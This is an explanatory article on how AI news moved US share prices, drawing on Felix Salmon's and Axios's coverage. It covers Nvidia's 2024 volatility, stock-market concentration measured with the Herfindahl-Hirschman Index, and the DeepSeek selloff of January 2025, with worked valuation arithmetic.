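# Felix Salmon on AI news and the stock market, from Nvidia's rise to the DeepSeek selloff and after

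## Felix Salmon and Nvidia's share price in 2024

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist who has hosted *Slate Money*, a weekly podcast on business and finance, since 2014. He was chief financial correspondent at the news site Axios from August 2018 to the end of May 2025. That October, Roush (2025) reported that Bloomberg had hired him as a senior writer. Before Axios, he spent five years at Reuters, where he won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism, in 2012.

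During 2024 and January 2025, Axios published several short articles about the effect of AI news on American share prices, especially those of the chip designer Nvidia. Salmon wrote some of them. His authorship of the others, including the one that deals most directly with Nvidia's swings, is unconfirmed, so their arguments are attributed here to Axios.

These pieces are all brief, with reading times of one or two minutes on his author page, Axios' *Felix Salmon*. A typical one starts from a recent price move, adds a few figures and offers an interpretation. The pieces are too short for a valuation model or a statistical test. They are good evidence of how an experienced observer interpreted the market that week, but much weaker evidence of why a price moved.

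### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. It first sold them for video games, but they also suit AI, because training and running a model both rely on multiplying very large grids of numbers. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment and writes the software that let thousands of GPUs work as one machine, so switching to another supplier is expensive for customers.

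Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, the companies that build and operate the biggest data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The New Statesman (2024) described Nvidia's position as an "economic moat", investors' term for an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. It estimated that £100 of Nvidia shares bought in the week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have made a profit of around £700 by September 2024.

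Axios' *Nvidia revenue soars to record amid growing questions about AI spend, competition* (2024) listed the challengers to Nvidia's moat at the end of that August. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, had just agreed to buy the engineering firm ZT Systems. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of Nvidia's customers were moving into its market.

### From expected profits to a share price

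A share is a claim on a company's future profits. The share price times the number of shares gives the company's market capitalisation, which is investors' collective estimate of what those profits are worth today. The textbook way to check that estimate is discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash the company is expected to produce in each future year, after marking down later cash by more than earlier cash. The yearly markdown, called the discount rate, accounts for the return an investor could get elsewhere and the risk that the cash never arrives.

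Suppose next year's cash is C, that it grows at a rate g every year after that, and that the discount rate is r. The first year's cash is worth C/(1+r) today, the second year's is worth C(1+g)/(1+r)², and each later term equals the one before it times (1+g)/(1+r). If g is smaller than r, this endless series has a simple sum:

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, the gap is four percentage points and the company is worth 25 times next year's cash. If the discount rate rises to 11% and growth falls to 5%, the gap becomes six points and the company is worth 16.7 times next year's cash. A company with a market capitalisation of $3.5 trillion would fall to about $2.3 trillion, even though next year's cash was unchanged.

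Most of the value comes from cash far in the future. In the 25-times case, the first five years of cash supply only 17% of the total, and 69% comes from after year ten. A small change of opinion about the 2030s is therefore enough to move today's price a great deal.

The formula is a simplification for a company like Nvidia, whose profits were growing far faster than any plausible discount rate. When g is above r, the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Analysts deal with this by forecasting the fast-growth years one at a time and applying the formula only from the point where they expect growth to settle down. They then also have to guess how fast profits will grow in those years and how many such years there will be.

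After world markets fell on Monday, 5 August 2024, Salmon distinguished the stock market's level from its direction in Axios' *The stock market didn't just fall out of a coconut tree* (2024). Nvidia had a market capitalisation of $2.4 trillion, or 58 times its yearly earnings, and a dividend yield of 0.04%, so its investors were paying almost entirely for future growth. It had lost more than 26% of its value, some $900 billion, in just over three weeks, which looked to Salmon like a bubble bursting.

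Both can be true in a discounted cash flow model. In the worked example, the price falls 26% if the gap between the two rates widens from 4 points to about 5.4. Investors can change their assumptions by that much and still be extremely optimistic by ordinary standards.

A week earlier he had covered a rise in Nvidia's shares. They closed on Tuesday 30 July at $103.73, 26% below their June peak. Microsoft then announced quarterly capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) of $19 billion, and Nvidia's shares jumped. Salmon explained in Axios (2024) that investors saw Nvidia as the main beneficiary. An agency report, TechCentral's *Nvidia adds R6-trillion to market value in a single day* (2024), put the gain at nearly 13%, or about $330 billion, then the largest one-day rise for any company on Wall Street. It gave news from AMD as a second cause.

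One quarter's orders cannot account for the gap between $330 billion and $19 billion, only part of which would ever reach Nvidia. Microsoft's announcement changed the outlook for many later quarters, at other companies as well as Microsoft. Salmon added that Microsoft's and Nvidia's fortunes "might no longer be entirely aligned", since the market was starting to focus on cash flow, and cash was moving from Microsoft to Nvidia.

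### The gambling explanation

In September 2024 Axios' *Nvidia's stock is a magnet for gamblers* linked the swings in the share price to gambling. Nvidia had earned $16.6 billion in its latest quarter, over $10 billion more than a year earlier. Most companies that earn that much, such as Apple or Saudi Aramco, are mature and will make about as much next year as this year. According to the article, nobody knew whether Nvidia's profits would collapse as an AI bubble burst, hold steady as AI spread, or keep growing at an extraordinary pace for years. Any estimate of the company's fundamental value (what its future profits are worth today) therefore rested on inputs that Axios called "realistically little more than blind guesses".

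Estimates of Nvidia's value depend heavily on guesses about its future profits. Four times the quarter's profit is $66 billion a year. If that profit is treated as cash and stays level for ever, it is worth about $660 billion at a 10% discount rate. Nvidia's market capitalisation at the time was about $3.1 trillion, so shareholders would have lost almost four-fifths of that value even in the middle future, in which nothing goes wrong. A careful analyst in 2024 could have defended growth of 20%, 30% or 40% a year for five years, followed by 4% a year. At the same discount rate, those assumptions give values of $2.2 trillion, $3.2 trillion and $4.6 trillion, and the second is close to the actual figure.

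"Blind" is too strong for the near future, because Microsoft had just published its spending and other large customers publish theirs too. The word applies a few years out, where most of the value is. Nvidia kept growing fast for at least two years. Axios' *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August 2026, more than double the figure of a year before.

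The article also argued that funds trading Nvidia options help to magnify the swings in the share price. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. It costs much less than the share, and its price rises or falls by a much larger percentage. Axios counted at least ten exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange, that did nothing but trade Nvidia options within the day.

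Axios did not explain the mechanism, but it is simple for one common type of fund. A fund that promises twice Nvidia's daily move and holds $100 million of investors' money needs $200 million of exposure to the shares. If the shares rise 10%, the fund's assets grow to $120 million and its exposure to $220 million, but it now needs $240 million of exposure, so the manager must buy another $20 million. If the shares fall 10%, the manager must sell $20 million. Such a fund buys after rises and sells after falls, whatever anyone thinks of Nvidia's prospects. How much this added to the swings of 2024 depends on the size of the funds relative to ordinary trading, and Axios gave no estimate.

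Axios reported that after Nvidia published its results on Wednesday 28 August, more than 44 million of its shares, worth over $5 billion, changed hands in one hour after the exchange had closed. By Thursday's opening, the total was 110 million shares, worth about $13 billion. For comparison, Axios noted that about $1.5 billion of ExxonMobil shares trade in a typical full day.

The comparison with ExxonMobil makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Nvidia's market capitalisation was about six times as large. The night's trading came to roughly 0.4% of Nvidia's value, against 0.3% of ExxonMobil's on an ordinary day. Nvidia had also just released its quarterly results, so this was not an ordinary night. Heavy trading in the small hours is still unusual. But the volume doesn't show who was trading, and Axios gave no data on the buyers when it said that sober institutional investors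 (professional organisations such as pension funds and hedge funds) "fear to tread" there.

### Nvidia as a meme stock

The article ended by calling Nvidia "the defining meme stock of the year". A meme stock is a share that people trade heavily because of its online popularity and price swings, more than its expected profits. The standard example is GameStop, a loss-making chain of video-game shops whose shares soared in early 2021 when they became popular with users of the forum Reddit. Warner (2021), in *‘HOLDING TO THE MOON’*, recorded a rise of 104% in one day that February, although GameStop had announced nothing that could have doubled the value of its future profits overnight.

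Nvidia fits half of the definition of a meme stock. It had the online following and the options traders, and Sosnick (2024), a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, called it by far the most active stock in the column *Question du Jour*. It doesn't fit the other half, because its price and profit rose by almost the same proportion. Quarterly profit had risen from under $6.6 billion to $16.6 billion in a year, a multiple of more than 2.5. ABC News' *Nvidia is Wall Street's 2nd-most valuable company* put the market capitalisation of a year earlier at around $1.15 trillion, so that had multiplied by about 2.7. Investors may have been paying too much for each dollar of profit, but if so, they were also paying too much in 2023, and memes aren't needed to explain the year's rise in the shares.

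The label may fit the short-run swings better. After the record gain of 31 July and the plunge of early August, the shares rallied by about 30% in two weeks. Sosnick remarked that the journalists who later pressed him to explain a fall had not asked him about that rally. The shares slipped again after the August results, even though Nvidia had beaten expectations. In *Nvidia's stock may be down after its latest results*, Meyer (2024) saw "no fundamental reason" for the drop. On 3 September the shares fell by more than 9%. Axios (2024) put the loss at $279 billion, then the largest any company had suffered in a day. The record stood until the DeepSeek selloff of January 2025.

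Gamblers could produce price moves like these, but so could ordinary investors revising their estimates of a very uncertain future, and on some of these days they had news to react to. On 3 September, weak manufacturing data revived fears about the economy, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies weighted by market capitalisation, fell 2%. The fall after Nvidia's results is the most likely to have been purely a change of mood, but a share priced for 30% growth can fall on good results if investors had privately hoped for better ones.

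Data on who was trading would help to settle the matter, and Salmon took up that question in the week of the August plunge. His Axios article was headlined *Retail investors bought the dip during Monday's stock market plunge*. Retail investors trade with their own money, and buying the dip means buying a share soon after its price falls, in the hope that it will recover. Researchers have long asked whether retail investors panic and sell when the market drops, and on Salmon's reading they did the opposite that Monday.

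Other counts from the same days differ. McGee (2024) reported several of them for Reuters in *Retail investors still buyers of US equities through rollercoaster markets*. Vanda Research, which tracks people who manage their own trading, found that they remained net buyers of Nvidia, Intel and AMD, and its analyst saw "no retail capitulation". Analysts at JPMorgan found that retail investors were "aggressive net sellers" on the Monday, mostly in the first hour. Both firms found that retail investors bought on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Customers of the trading app Robinhood deposited $500 million on the Monday, against a daily average of under $350 million in the previous quarter, though they may not have used all of that money to buy shares.

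Bloomberg (2024) reported the opposite of Salmon's headline, saying that newer investors sold on the Monday while professionals bought the dip. It cited Goldman Sachs, which said hedge funds bought individual US shares at the fastest pace since March, and JPMorgan, which put institutional investors' net purchases at $14 billion.

Salmon's claim looks sound for the week as a whole and for Nvidia in particular, but it is doubtful across all shares on the Monday itself. Interactive Brokers' figures, which the newsletter The Peak obtained, support him on Nvidia, though the amounts are small. Customers' average daily net buying over five days rose from 83,000 shares to 97,000 once the Monday entered the average. That implies they bought about 70,000 more shares, net, than on the day that dropped out. At around $100 a share, the difference is about $7 million, in a company whose market value had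 just fallen by $900 billion.

None of this shows that amateurs drove Nvidia's price down in August. If Vanda is right, they softened the fall. That is hardly what one would expect from the gambling explanation, though it fits a crowd that treats every drop as a chance to bet on a rebound.

The label is also dated. By July 2025 meme-stock traders had taken up Krispy Kreme, the camera maker GoPro and the online house-buyer Opendoor, and Peter Atwater, who studies retail investors, told Fortune (2025) that the boldest traders had already left for digital tokens and prediction markets. Nvidia's shares meanwhile became steadier relative to those of its peers. Kawa's May 2026 article *Nvidia* described the company's change from a "high-beta leader to a low-beta laggard" among AI shares, where beta measures how far a share moves when the market moves. Nvidia was more famous than ever by then, so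 fame alone cannot have determined the size of its share-price swings. The next large fall came with news about the company itself. In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, Thompson (2026) put Nvidia's market capitalisation nearly 40% below October's by 17 November 2026, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

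## December 2024: how much of the US stock market sits in a few companies

When Nvidia's shares fall, people who never decided to buy them also lose money. Many own the shares through an index fund, which invests in every company in an index such as the S&P 500. A company's weight in that index is its market capitalisation as a percentage of the combined market capitalisation of all the companies in it, counting only shares that the public can trade.

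A successful company's weight in an index fund grows without the fund buying more shares. If a company at 6% of the index doubles in price while all the others stay flat, its weight rises to 11.3%. *In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026), written for the firm that runs the S&P 500, reports that the ten largest companies of June 2025 had joined the index at an average weight of 0.58% and peaked at an average of 4.37%. Index investors owned these companies throughout the rise and ended up with a much larger share of their savings in them.

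By the end of 2024, Apple alone made up 7.6% of the S&P 500, as much as the smallest 217 companies combined, according to Berkin and Liu of the fund manager Bridgeway. Someone with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund had $76 in Apple. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, reported that nearly two-thirds of savers in Fidelity's 401(k) plans, a type of workplace pension, keep everything in a target-date fund, which chooses the mix of shares and bonds for them based on when they expect to retire.

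### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

In December 2024 Axios' *Stock market is more concentrated than ever, raising risks* measured the market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few companies dominate an industry. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage weight. Squaring makes the largest companies count for far more. Apple's 7.6% contributes about 58 points, while a company at 0.1% contributes a hundredth of a point.

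Axios illustrated the scale with two hypothetical markets. If 500 companies each make up 0.2% of the index, each share squared is 0.04 and the HHI is 20, the lowest possible. If five companies make up 10% each and the other 495 make up 0.1% each, the five contribute 100 points each and the rest add about 5 in total, for an HHI of about 505.

An HHI reading is easier to picture when converted into the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, often called the effective number of stocks. This number is 10,000 divided by the HHI, because in a market of n equal companies, each weighs 100/n per cent and the HHI is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n.

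| Market | HHI | Effective number of stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 equal companies | 20 | 500 |
| S&P 500, March 2000 | 123 | 81 |
| S&P 500, August 2020 | 159 | 63 |
| S&P 500, end of May 2024 | 184 | 54 |
| S&P 500, December 2024 | 207 | 48 |
| Five companies at 10% each | 505 | 20 |

The May 2024 reading comes from an earlier version of the article, Axios' *The stock market's concentration, in one chart* (2024), which left open whether the rise was good or bad for investors. By December the HHI had risen further. Axios attributed this to the AI boom and Donald Trump's election, and concluded that "concentration, by its nature, is risky".

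Other counts are close. MFS (2024), a fund manager, put the effective number at 45 that December, down from 83 five years earlier and 125 ten years earlier. Berkin and Liu got just over 46. They treated Alphabet's two share classes as one company, which raises the HHI and probably explains most of the difference from Axios' figure.

However, the headline's "more concentrated than ever" is wrong. Edwards and Didio list the weights of the ten largest companies in June 1965, when AT&T was 9.1% of the index and General Motors 7.1%. The squares of those ten weights add up to 201. Even if the remaining companies had all been the same size, they would have added nearly 8 more, so the HHI was at least 209. Berkin and Liu's data start in 1970 and MFS's in 1973, so neither includes 1965.

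### Halving the largest companies

Axios warned that in a normal market, investors could shrug off a halving of three or four companies' share prices, but not if the companies included the likes of Apple and Microsoft. The article did not put a number on the damage. The calculation is short:

fall in the index = the sum of each company's weight × its own fall

*Concentration* (2024), by the market research firm Bespoke, reports that Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Broadcom, another chip designer, made up 21.5% of the index in late December. If all four had lost half their value, the index would have fallen by 10.75%. Broadcom was the smallest, at no more than 2.5%, so the same loss in only the other three would have lowered the index by at least 9.5%. In an index of 500 equally weighted companies, halving the value of any four would lower it by 0.4%.

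No real market has been that even, so the past is a fairer comparison. In 2015 the ten largest companies made up 17% of the index, according to *It's a Concentrated World* by the financial adviser Carlson (2026). If all ten had lost half their value, the index would have fallen 8.5%, less than the fall from halving four companies at the 2024 weights. Axios was right that the exposure had grown a lot within a decade. But in June 1965 the four largest companies made up 24.7% of the index, and halving their value would have lowered it by 12.3%.

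A fall of 11% is unpleasant but not rare. The calculation assumes that the other companies hold steady, which is hard to imagine if Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia lose half their value. If the rest of the index fell by just 10% at the same time, the total loss would be 18.6%.

### The case that concentration is harmless

Mark Kritzman, who runs the investment firm Windham Capital, and David Turkington of State Street Associates dispute the idea that concentration makes the market riskier. In their 2025 paper, *The Fallacy of Concentration*, they agreed that the market was nearly as concentrated as it had been at any time in a century, then tested whether that had increased its risk.

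Kritzman and Turkington first tested a trading rule that reduces an investor's holding of shares as the market becomes more concentrated. Their data on individual companies began only in 1998, so they measured concentration across 49 industries to extend the history back to 1926. Each month, the rule compares the current effective number with all earlier ones. If it ranks at the 20th percentile, meaning that the market has usually been less concentrated, the investor puts 20% in shares and 80% in cash. The rule kept an average of 67.8% in shares over the whole period, so they compared it with an investor who held that percentage throughout.

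The steady investor earned 5.6% a year more than cash, against 4.7% for the rule, and ended with more than twice as much money. The rule was also riskier. Its returns varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.1%, against 10.7% for the steady investor.

The result for risk is weaker than it looks, because moving in and out of shares adds risk whatever the reason. An investor who tossed a coin each month to decide whether to put 100% or 35.6% in shares would also average 67.8%, but with a standard deviation of about 11.8%, even though the decision ignored concentration. The lower return is harder to explain away, since investors who avoided concentrated markets missed good years.

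In a second test, they measured the concentration of ten S&P 500 sectors, such as energy and health care, at the end of every year from 1998 to 2023. They then checked whether those 260 readings predicted the sector's return, volatility (the size of its price swings) or worst loss in the following year. None of the relationships was statistically significant, and concentration explained at most 0.4% of the variation. The test deliberately removed anything that affected all sectors in the same year. That is reasonable for comparing energy with health care, but it also removes much of the effect of a crash that spreads from the largest companies to the others.

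The third test compared large companies with small ones. Kritzman and Turkington split the S&P 500 into five groups of equal total value, so the top group held eight companies on average and the bottom group 328. The annual volatility of daily returns was 22.6% for the top group and 21.9% for the bottom group, which they called "essentially the same". But it was 19.6% or 19.7% for the three groups in between. The largest companies were about 15% more volatile than those middle groups, a modest difference that supports Axios's view.

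They explained the overall result by noting that a giant company is many businesses in one legal entity. It sells more products in more countries than a small company does, and it can borrow more cheaply in bad times. Axios later came to accept much of this. In March 2026, its *Superstar companies dominate the stock market* summarised the research and concluded that a few dominant companies might be fine for investors, if not for everyone else.

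Another dispute is whether high concentration is followed by lower returns in the following years. Berkin and Liu found that earlier peaks in concentration, in the early 1970s and around 2000, came before heavy losses. Goldman Sachs published both views. Its strategist David Kostin argued that high concentration goes with lower long-run returns, and Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian disagreed. Two peaks are very little evidence, and they don't help investors decide when to sell. The HHI passed its March 2000 record in June 2020, and anyone who sold shares then missed a gain of more than 25% in 2024.

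The market's history after 1965 gives some support to each side. Three of that year's ten giants eventually entered bankruptcy proceedings, and all ten shrank as a share of the index. Share prices rose only 1.2% a year in the first decade. Over the whole sixty years they rose 7.4% a year, because companies that were tiny or didn't yet exist in 1965 grew to replace the giants. Advisor Perspectives (2026) sided with Kritzman and Turkington on concentration but warned that expected long-term returns on American shares were extremely low.

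### One shared bet

A simple model shows why the HHI on its own says little about risk. Suppose that all shares are equally volatile and that every pair has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if their prices move independently and 1 if they move in step. Then:

index volatility = share volatility × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × HHI / 10,000)

If each share has a volatility of 30% and each pair of shares has a correlation of 0.3, raising the HHI from 123 to 207, the whole increase between March 2000 and December 2024, raises the index's volatility from 16.7% to 16.8%. Also raising the correlation to 0.4 brings it to 19.3%. On these assumptions, Kritzman and Turkington were bound to find little effect from concentration alone.

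The better reply to them is therefore that the largest companies' fortunes are correlated. In early 2026 Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere* described shares, bonds and private lending as gathering "around a single bet" on AI. Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips to the hyperscalers, which are also among the largest companies in the index. If AI products never earn enough to pay for the data centres, the hyperscalers will have wasted their capital spending and the chipmakers will lose their orders. A company with a hundred products is less diversified than it looks if its share price depends on one of them. The HHI doesn't measure this, since five companies at 10% each score 505 whether or not they all sell AI.

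Bespoke's figures support this. The eight largest companies at the end of 2024 came from only three sectors, the fewest since at least 1993. The most common number over that period was six. Carlson's main reassurance is that the ten largest companies earn almost 40% of the index's profits and make up almost 40% of its value. That is also less reassuring if those profits depend on the same spending.

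But the companies only partly share the bet. Nvidia profits from capital spending that uses up Microsoft's cash, so a cut could hurt Nvidia and help Microsoft. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) reported that correlations between American shares fell in July 2026, and that options prices implied investors expected unusually large gaps between companies' returns. But that was a fairly calm month for the index, and correlations often jump in a panic.

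### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

Published figures for the years after the Axios article disagree, sometimes because they count different things. *AI concentration is everywhere* gives the most alarming figure, nearly half of the S&P 500 for the eight largest companies, but index weights don't support it. Bespoke had the top eight at 35.6% in December 2024. The weights for 18 August 2026 in Equibles' *S&P 500* (2026), which lists the holdings of a large index fund, add up to 35.8% for the top eight, with Alphabet's two share classes combined.

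"Nearly half" does fit a much longer list. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, put 41 AI-related companies at 48.7% of the index in October 2026. That list includes eight electric and other utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so the total depends on how much of their business one counts as AI. If all 41 fell by 30% and nothing else moved, the index would lose 14.6%. Bianco also found that the correlation between the AI group and the rest of the index had turned slightly negative, which would reduce the index's loss if it lasted.

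Most figures for the ten largest companies' share of the index are between 37% and 39%. *Stock Market Concentration Hits New Highs* (Taylor, 2025) gives 37.3% for December 2024 and 38.0% for July 2025. The Equibles weights give 38.7% for August 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 39% that November, after Nvidia's fall. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) gives a higher figure, 43% in mid-July. That fits the August weights only if the ten did about 16% worse than the rest of the index in five weeks. Investors did move towards cheaper and steadier shares in July, but a gap that large is hard to believe, so about 39% is the safer figure.

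The HHI had hardly moved either. Calculated from the August 2026 weights, with an estimate for the smallest companies, it was about 212 if Alphabet's share classes count separately and 227 if they count as one. But Micron, which makes memory chips for AI data centres, had replaced the carmaker Tesla in the top eight. Three chip companies, Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, now made up 12.4% of the index.

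## January 2025: the DeepSeek selloff and Salmon's explanation

On Monday 27 January 2025, bad news about AI hit several of the index's largest companies at once. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $593 billion of its market capitalisation. That was more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Most reports blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer affiliated with a hedge fund, which had released a strong and very cheap model a week earlier.

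Axios offered its explanation in two short articles, on 28 and 31 January. Salmon's authorship of both is unconfirmed.

### From V3 to the selloff

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024, and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* explains that DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.8 million GPU-hours (2,048 Nvidia GPUs running for about two months) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took around 30 million GPU-hours to train. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and trial runs.

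On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science tests. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Anyone could download R1 and run it on their own machines.

American markets were closed that day for a public holiday. AI shares rallied that Wednesday, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

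Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge fund analyst, started writing "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock" on Friday 24 January. He posted the essay of nearly 12,000 words early on Saturday, and by that night 1,500 people were reading it at once, according to a MarketWatch profile reproduced in SemiWiki's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. On Sunday DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The selloff began in Asia on Monday, and Nvidia opened about 12.5% down in New York.

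### What fell on Monday

The heaviest losses were among companies that supply AI data centres. Shares in Broadcom and Marvell, which also design chips, fell further than Nvidia's, while NBC Connecticut reported a much smaller fall at AMD. Good (2025) recorded falls of more than 20% at several power companies that had expected to sell electricity to data centres. Fortune (2025) reported a steep drop at Oracle, one of Stargate's main investors, and MNI reported another at the memory-chip maker Micron.

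| Company | Role in AI | Change on 27 January | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% | Taboga |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Micron | Memory chips | −14.1% (during the day) | MNI |
| AMD | Chips | −6.4% | NBC Connecticut |
| Oracle | Data centres | about −15% | Fortune |
| Vistra | Electricity | more than −28% | Good |
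| Constellation Energy | Electricity | nearly −21% | Good |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | −4.2% | Taboga |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −2.1% | Taboga |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | +0.2% | Taboga |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +1.9% | Taboga |

Fortune's figure for Oracle probably predates the close, since its figure for Broadcom is larger than Broadcom's closing loss. Bank of America's analysts gave Vistra a neutral rating that day, which may have added to its loss. But Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%, Outpace Semiconductor Rout* lists seven companies with losses of that size, so Vistra's was not unusual.

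The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite fell much less. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq, which holds more technology companies, lost 3.1%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies in which Nvidia has little weight, rose 0.7%.

Nvidia alone caused most of the S&P 500's fall. Judging by the December weights of the largest companies, it made up 6% to 7% of the index, so its 17% drop accounted for 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points of the index's 1.5-point fall, or roughly 70% to 80%. Broadcom, at no more than 2.5% of the index, accounted for up to 0.4 points more, and the remaining stocks, taken together, barely moved.

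Axios' *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* (2025) reported the same pattern: Apple gained more than $100 billion while Nvidia lost $600 billion. According to the article, cheap AI hurts companies that sell it and helps the far more numerous companies that buy it. *Why vol markets shrugged off Nvidia rout* lists record gaps between companies' returns among the reasons the selloff did not become a wider collapse. Although the largest companies shared a bet on AI, some gained that day while others lost.

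### Who sold?

Axios' 28 January article *How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday* was about the people trading. Almost 800 million Nvidia shares changed hands that Monday at an average price of $120.95, or just under $100 billion in total, the most in Nvidia's history. On Tuesday the shares rose 8.7% to $128.76, recovering about 43% of Monday's loss.

Axios reported that customers of Interactive Brokers had bought over 200,000 more Nvidia shares than they sold, compared with fewer than 5,000 more the day before. It concluded that retail investors had bought the dip and that the sellers could only have been institutions. But professionals had known about R1 since 20 January, and Axios could see no obvious reason for them to wait a week to sell.

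Retail investors did buy the dip. NECN's *Small investors bought the dip in Nvidia by a record amount Monday* cites a Vanda Research estimate that they bought $562 million more Nvidia stock than they sold. The evidence from Interactive Brokers is much weaker, because it covers only one firm's customers and 200,000 shares were worth only about $24 million. The number may not even refer to shares, since Kawa's *Traders are aggressively buying the Nvidia dip and leveraged editions of Nvidia* reported a surplus of 200,000 buy orders.

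Axios was right that other investors must have been net sellers. Every purchase is also a sale, so if retail investors bought $562 million more than they sold, everyone else sold $562 million more than they bought. But that is less than 0.6% of the day's trading, so on Vanda's figures there need not have been any of the "massive net sellers" Axios asked about. Most institutions that sold could have sold to other institutions.

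The day's trading also does not show who drove the price down, because about three-quarters of the fall had happened by the time the New York market opened. A price can drop that far on few trades if buyers withdraw their offers and make lower ones.

Some of the selling after that was automatic, because funds that promise twice Nvidia's daily move must sell when it falls. Kawa mentions one that lost about 34% on the Monday. After a 17% fall in Nvidia, such a fund must sell $340 million of exposure if it began the day with $1 billion of assets. Funds with combined assets of $1.7 billion would have sold enough to match Vanda's figure for net retail buying.

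Axios also claimed that retail investors had made "billions of dollars" in 24 hours. But it estimated that someone who paid Monday's average price was up 6.5% by Tuesday's close, which comes to about $37 million on net purchases of $562 million. Retail investors who already owned Nvidia gained far more than that on Tuesday, but they had lost about twice as much on Monday.

### "The AI bubble didn't burst"

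Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* argued that by 31 January investors had changed their minds about which companies would profit from AI but still had faith in AI itself. Nvidia was still worth over $3 trillion, 24% more than Alphabet or Amazon, which Axios said was "not what a burst bubble looks like".

A high market capitalisation is poor evidence on that point, because a company can be worth $3 trillion and still be overpriced. Nvidia was also worth up to 14% less than on the previous Friday. The better evidence is that money moved between companies instead of leaving all of them.

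The article recommended Emanuel's essay as the best guide to what had changed. Emanuel expected AI to transform the economy but doubted one company could keep most of the profits. He questioned how long Nvidia could sustain its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products. He put that margin at about 75% for the whole company and above 90% for its best data-centre chips.

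*The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises the four advantages that Emanuel thought protected those margins. Nvidia had reliable driver software, and CUDA, its programming system, had become the industry standard. It owned the technology for connecting thousands of GPUs, and it could put its huge profits into research.

Emanuel saw a threat to each of them. New programming tools let developers write code that runs on several makers' chips, and AI models were becoming able to translate CUDA code. Cerebras built a chip so large that it relied less on fast connections between chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other big customers were designing their own chips, which they could use at cost. And DeepSeek had shown how much computing the industry could save.

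Emanuel asked what would happen if Nvidia's gross margin slipped from 75% to 70%, still very high for a chip company. A chip that costs $25 to make would sell for $83 instead of $100, and the gross profit on it would fall by 22%, from $75 to $58. If investors had expected the higher margin to last, that drop in profit would more than account for Monday's fall.

In his essay, Emanuel ranked DeepSeek's efficiency as perhaps the most damaging threat of all, so Axios understated its role when it said he treated DeepSeek mainly as proof that others could compete. In his interview with MarketWatch, however, he said the big customers' own chips had convinced him, which is closer to Axios's account. He thought DeepSeek trained its models about 45 times more efficiently than its leading rivals, but that looks too high, since the comparison with Llama 3.1 gives a ratio of about 11.

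Axios added that small changes to the growth rate and discount rate in a discounted cash flow model could take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value. The constant-growth formula supports this. With a 10% discount rate and 6% growth, cutting expected growth by about 0.8 points widens the gap between the two rates from 4 points to 4.8 and lowers the value by 17%. Cash flow would then be 7.5% lower than previously expected after ten years, and 21% lower after thirty. Losing a trillion dollars from Friday's $3.5 trillion would require the gap to widen by 1.6 points.

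Milwaukee Independent reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.62% to 4.52% as investors looked for safety. Lower yields normally support share prices by reducing the discount rate, so investors must have expected less cash from Nvidia or demanded a higher return for the risk of owning it.

The weakest part of the article is its claim that "AI stocks in general didn't have a particularly bad day on Monday". This is fair for the four hyperscalers, which lost about 1% on average, but wrong for most suppliers, including Broadcom, Oracle, Micron and Constellation Energy. Funds holding a broad mix of AI companies were in between. Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* gives losses of 2.7% to 4.3% for the three largest, around two to three times the S&P 500's loss.

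Meta was the article's main example of a healthy AI stock, up 6.1% from Friday to Thursday. But it rose only 1.9% on the day of the selloff, and it published its quarterly results that Wednesday.

The article also repeated the meme-stock argument, saying that the traders behind Nvidia's rise in 2024 "always move on eventually". That is hard to reconcile with the article from three days earlier, because retail investors had just bought a record amount.

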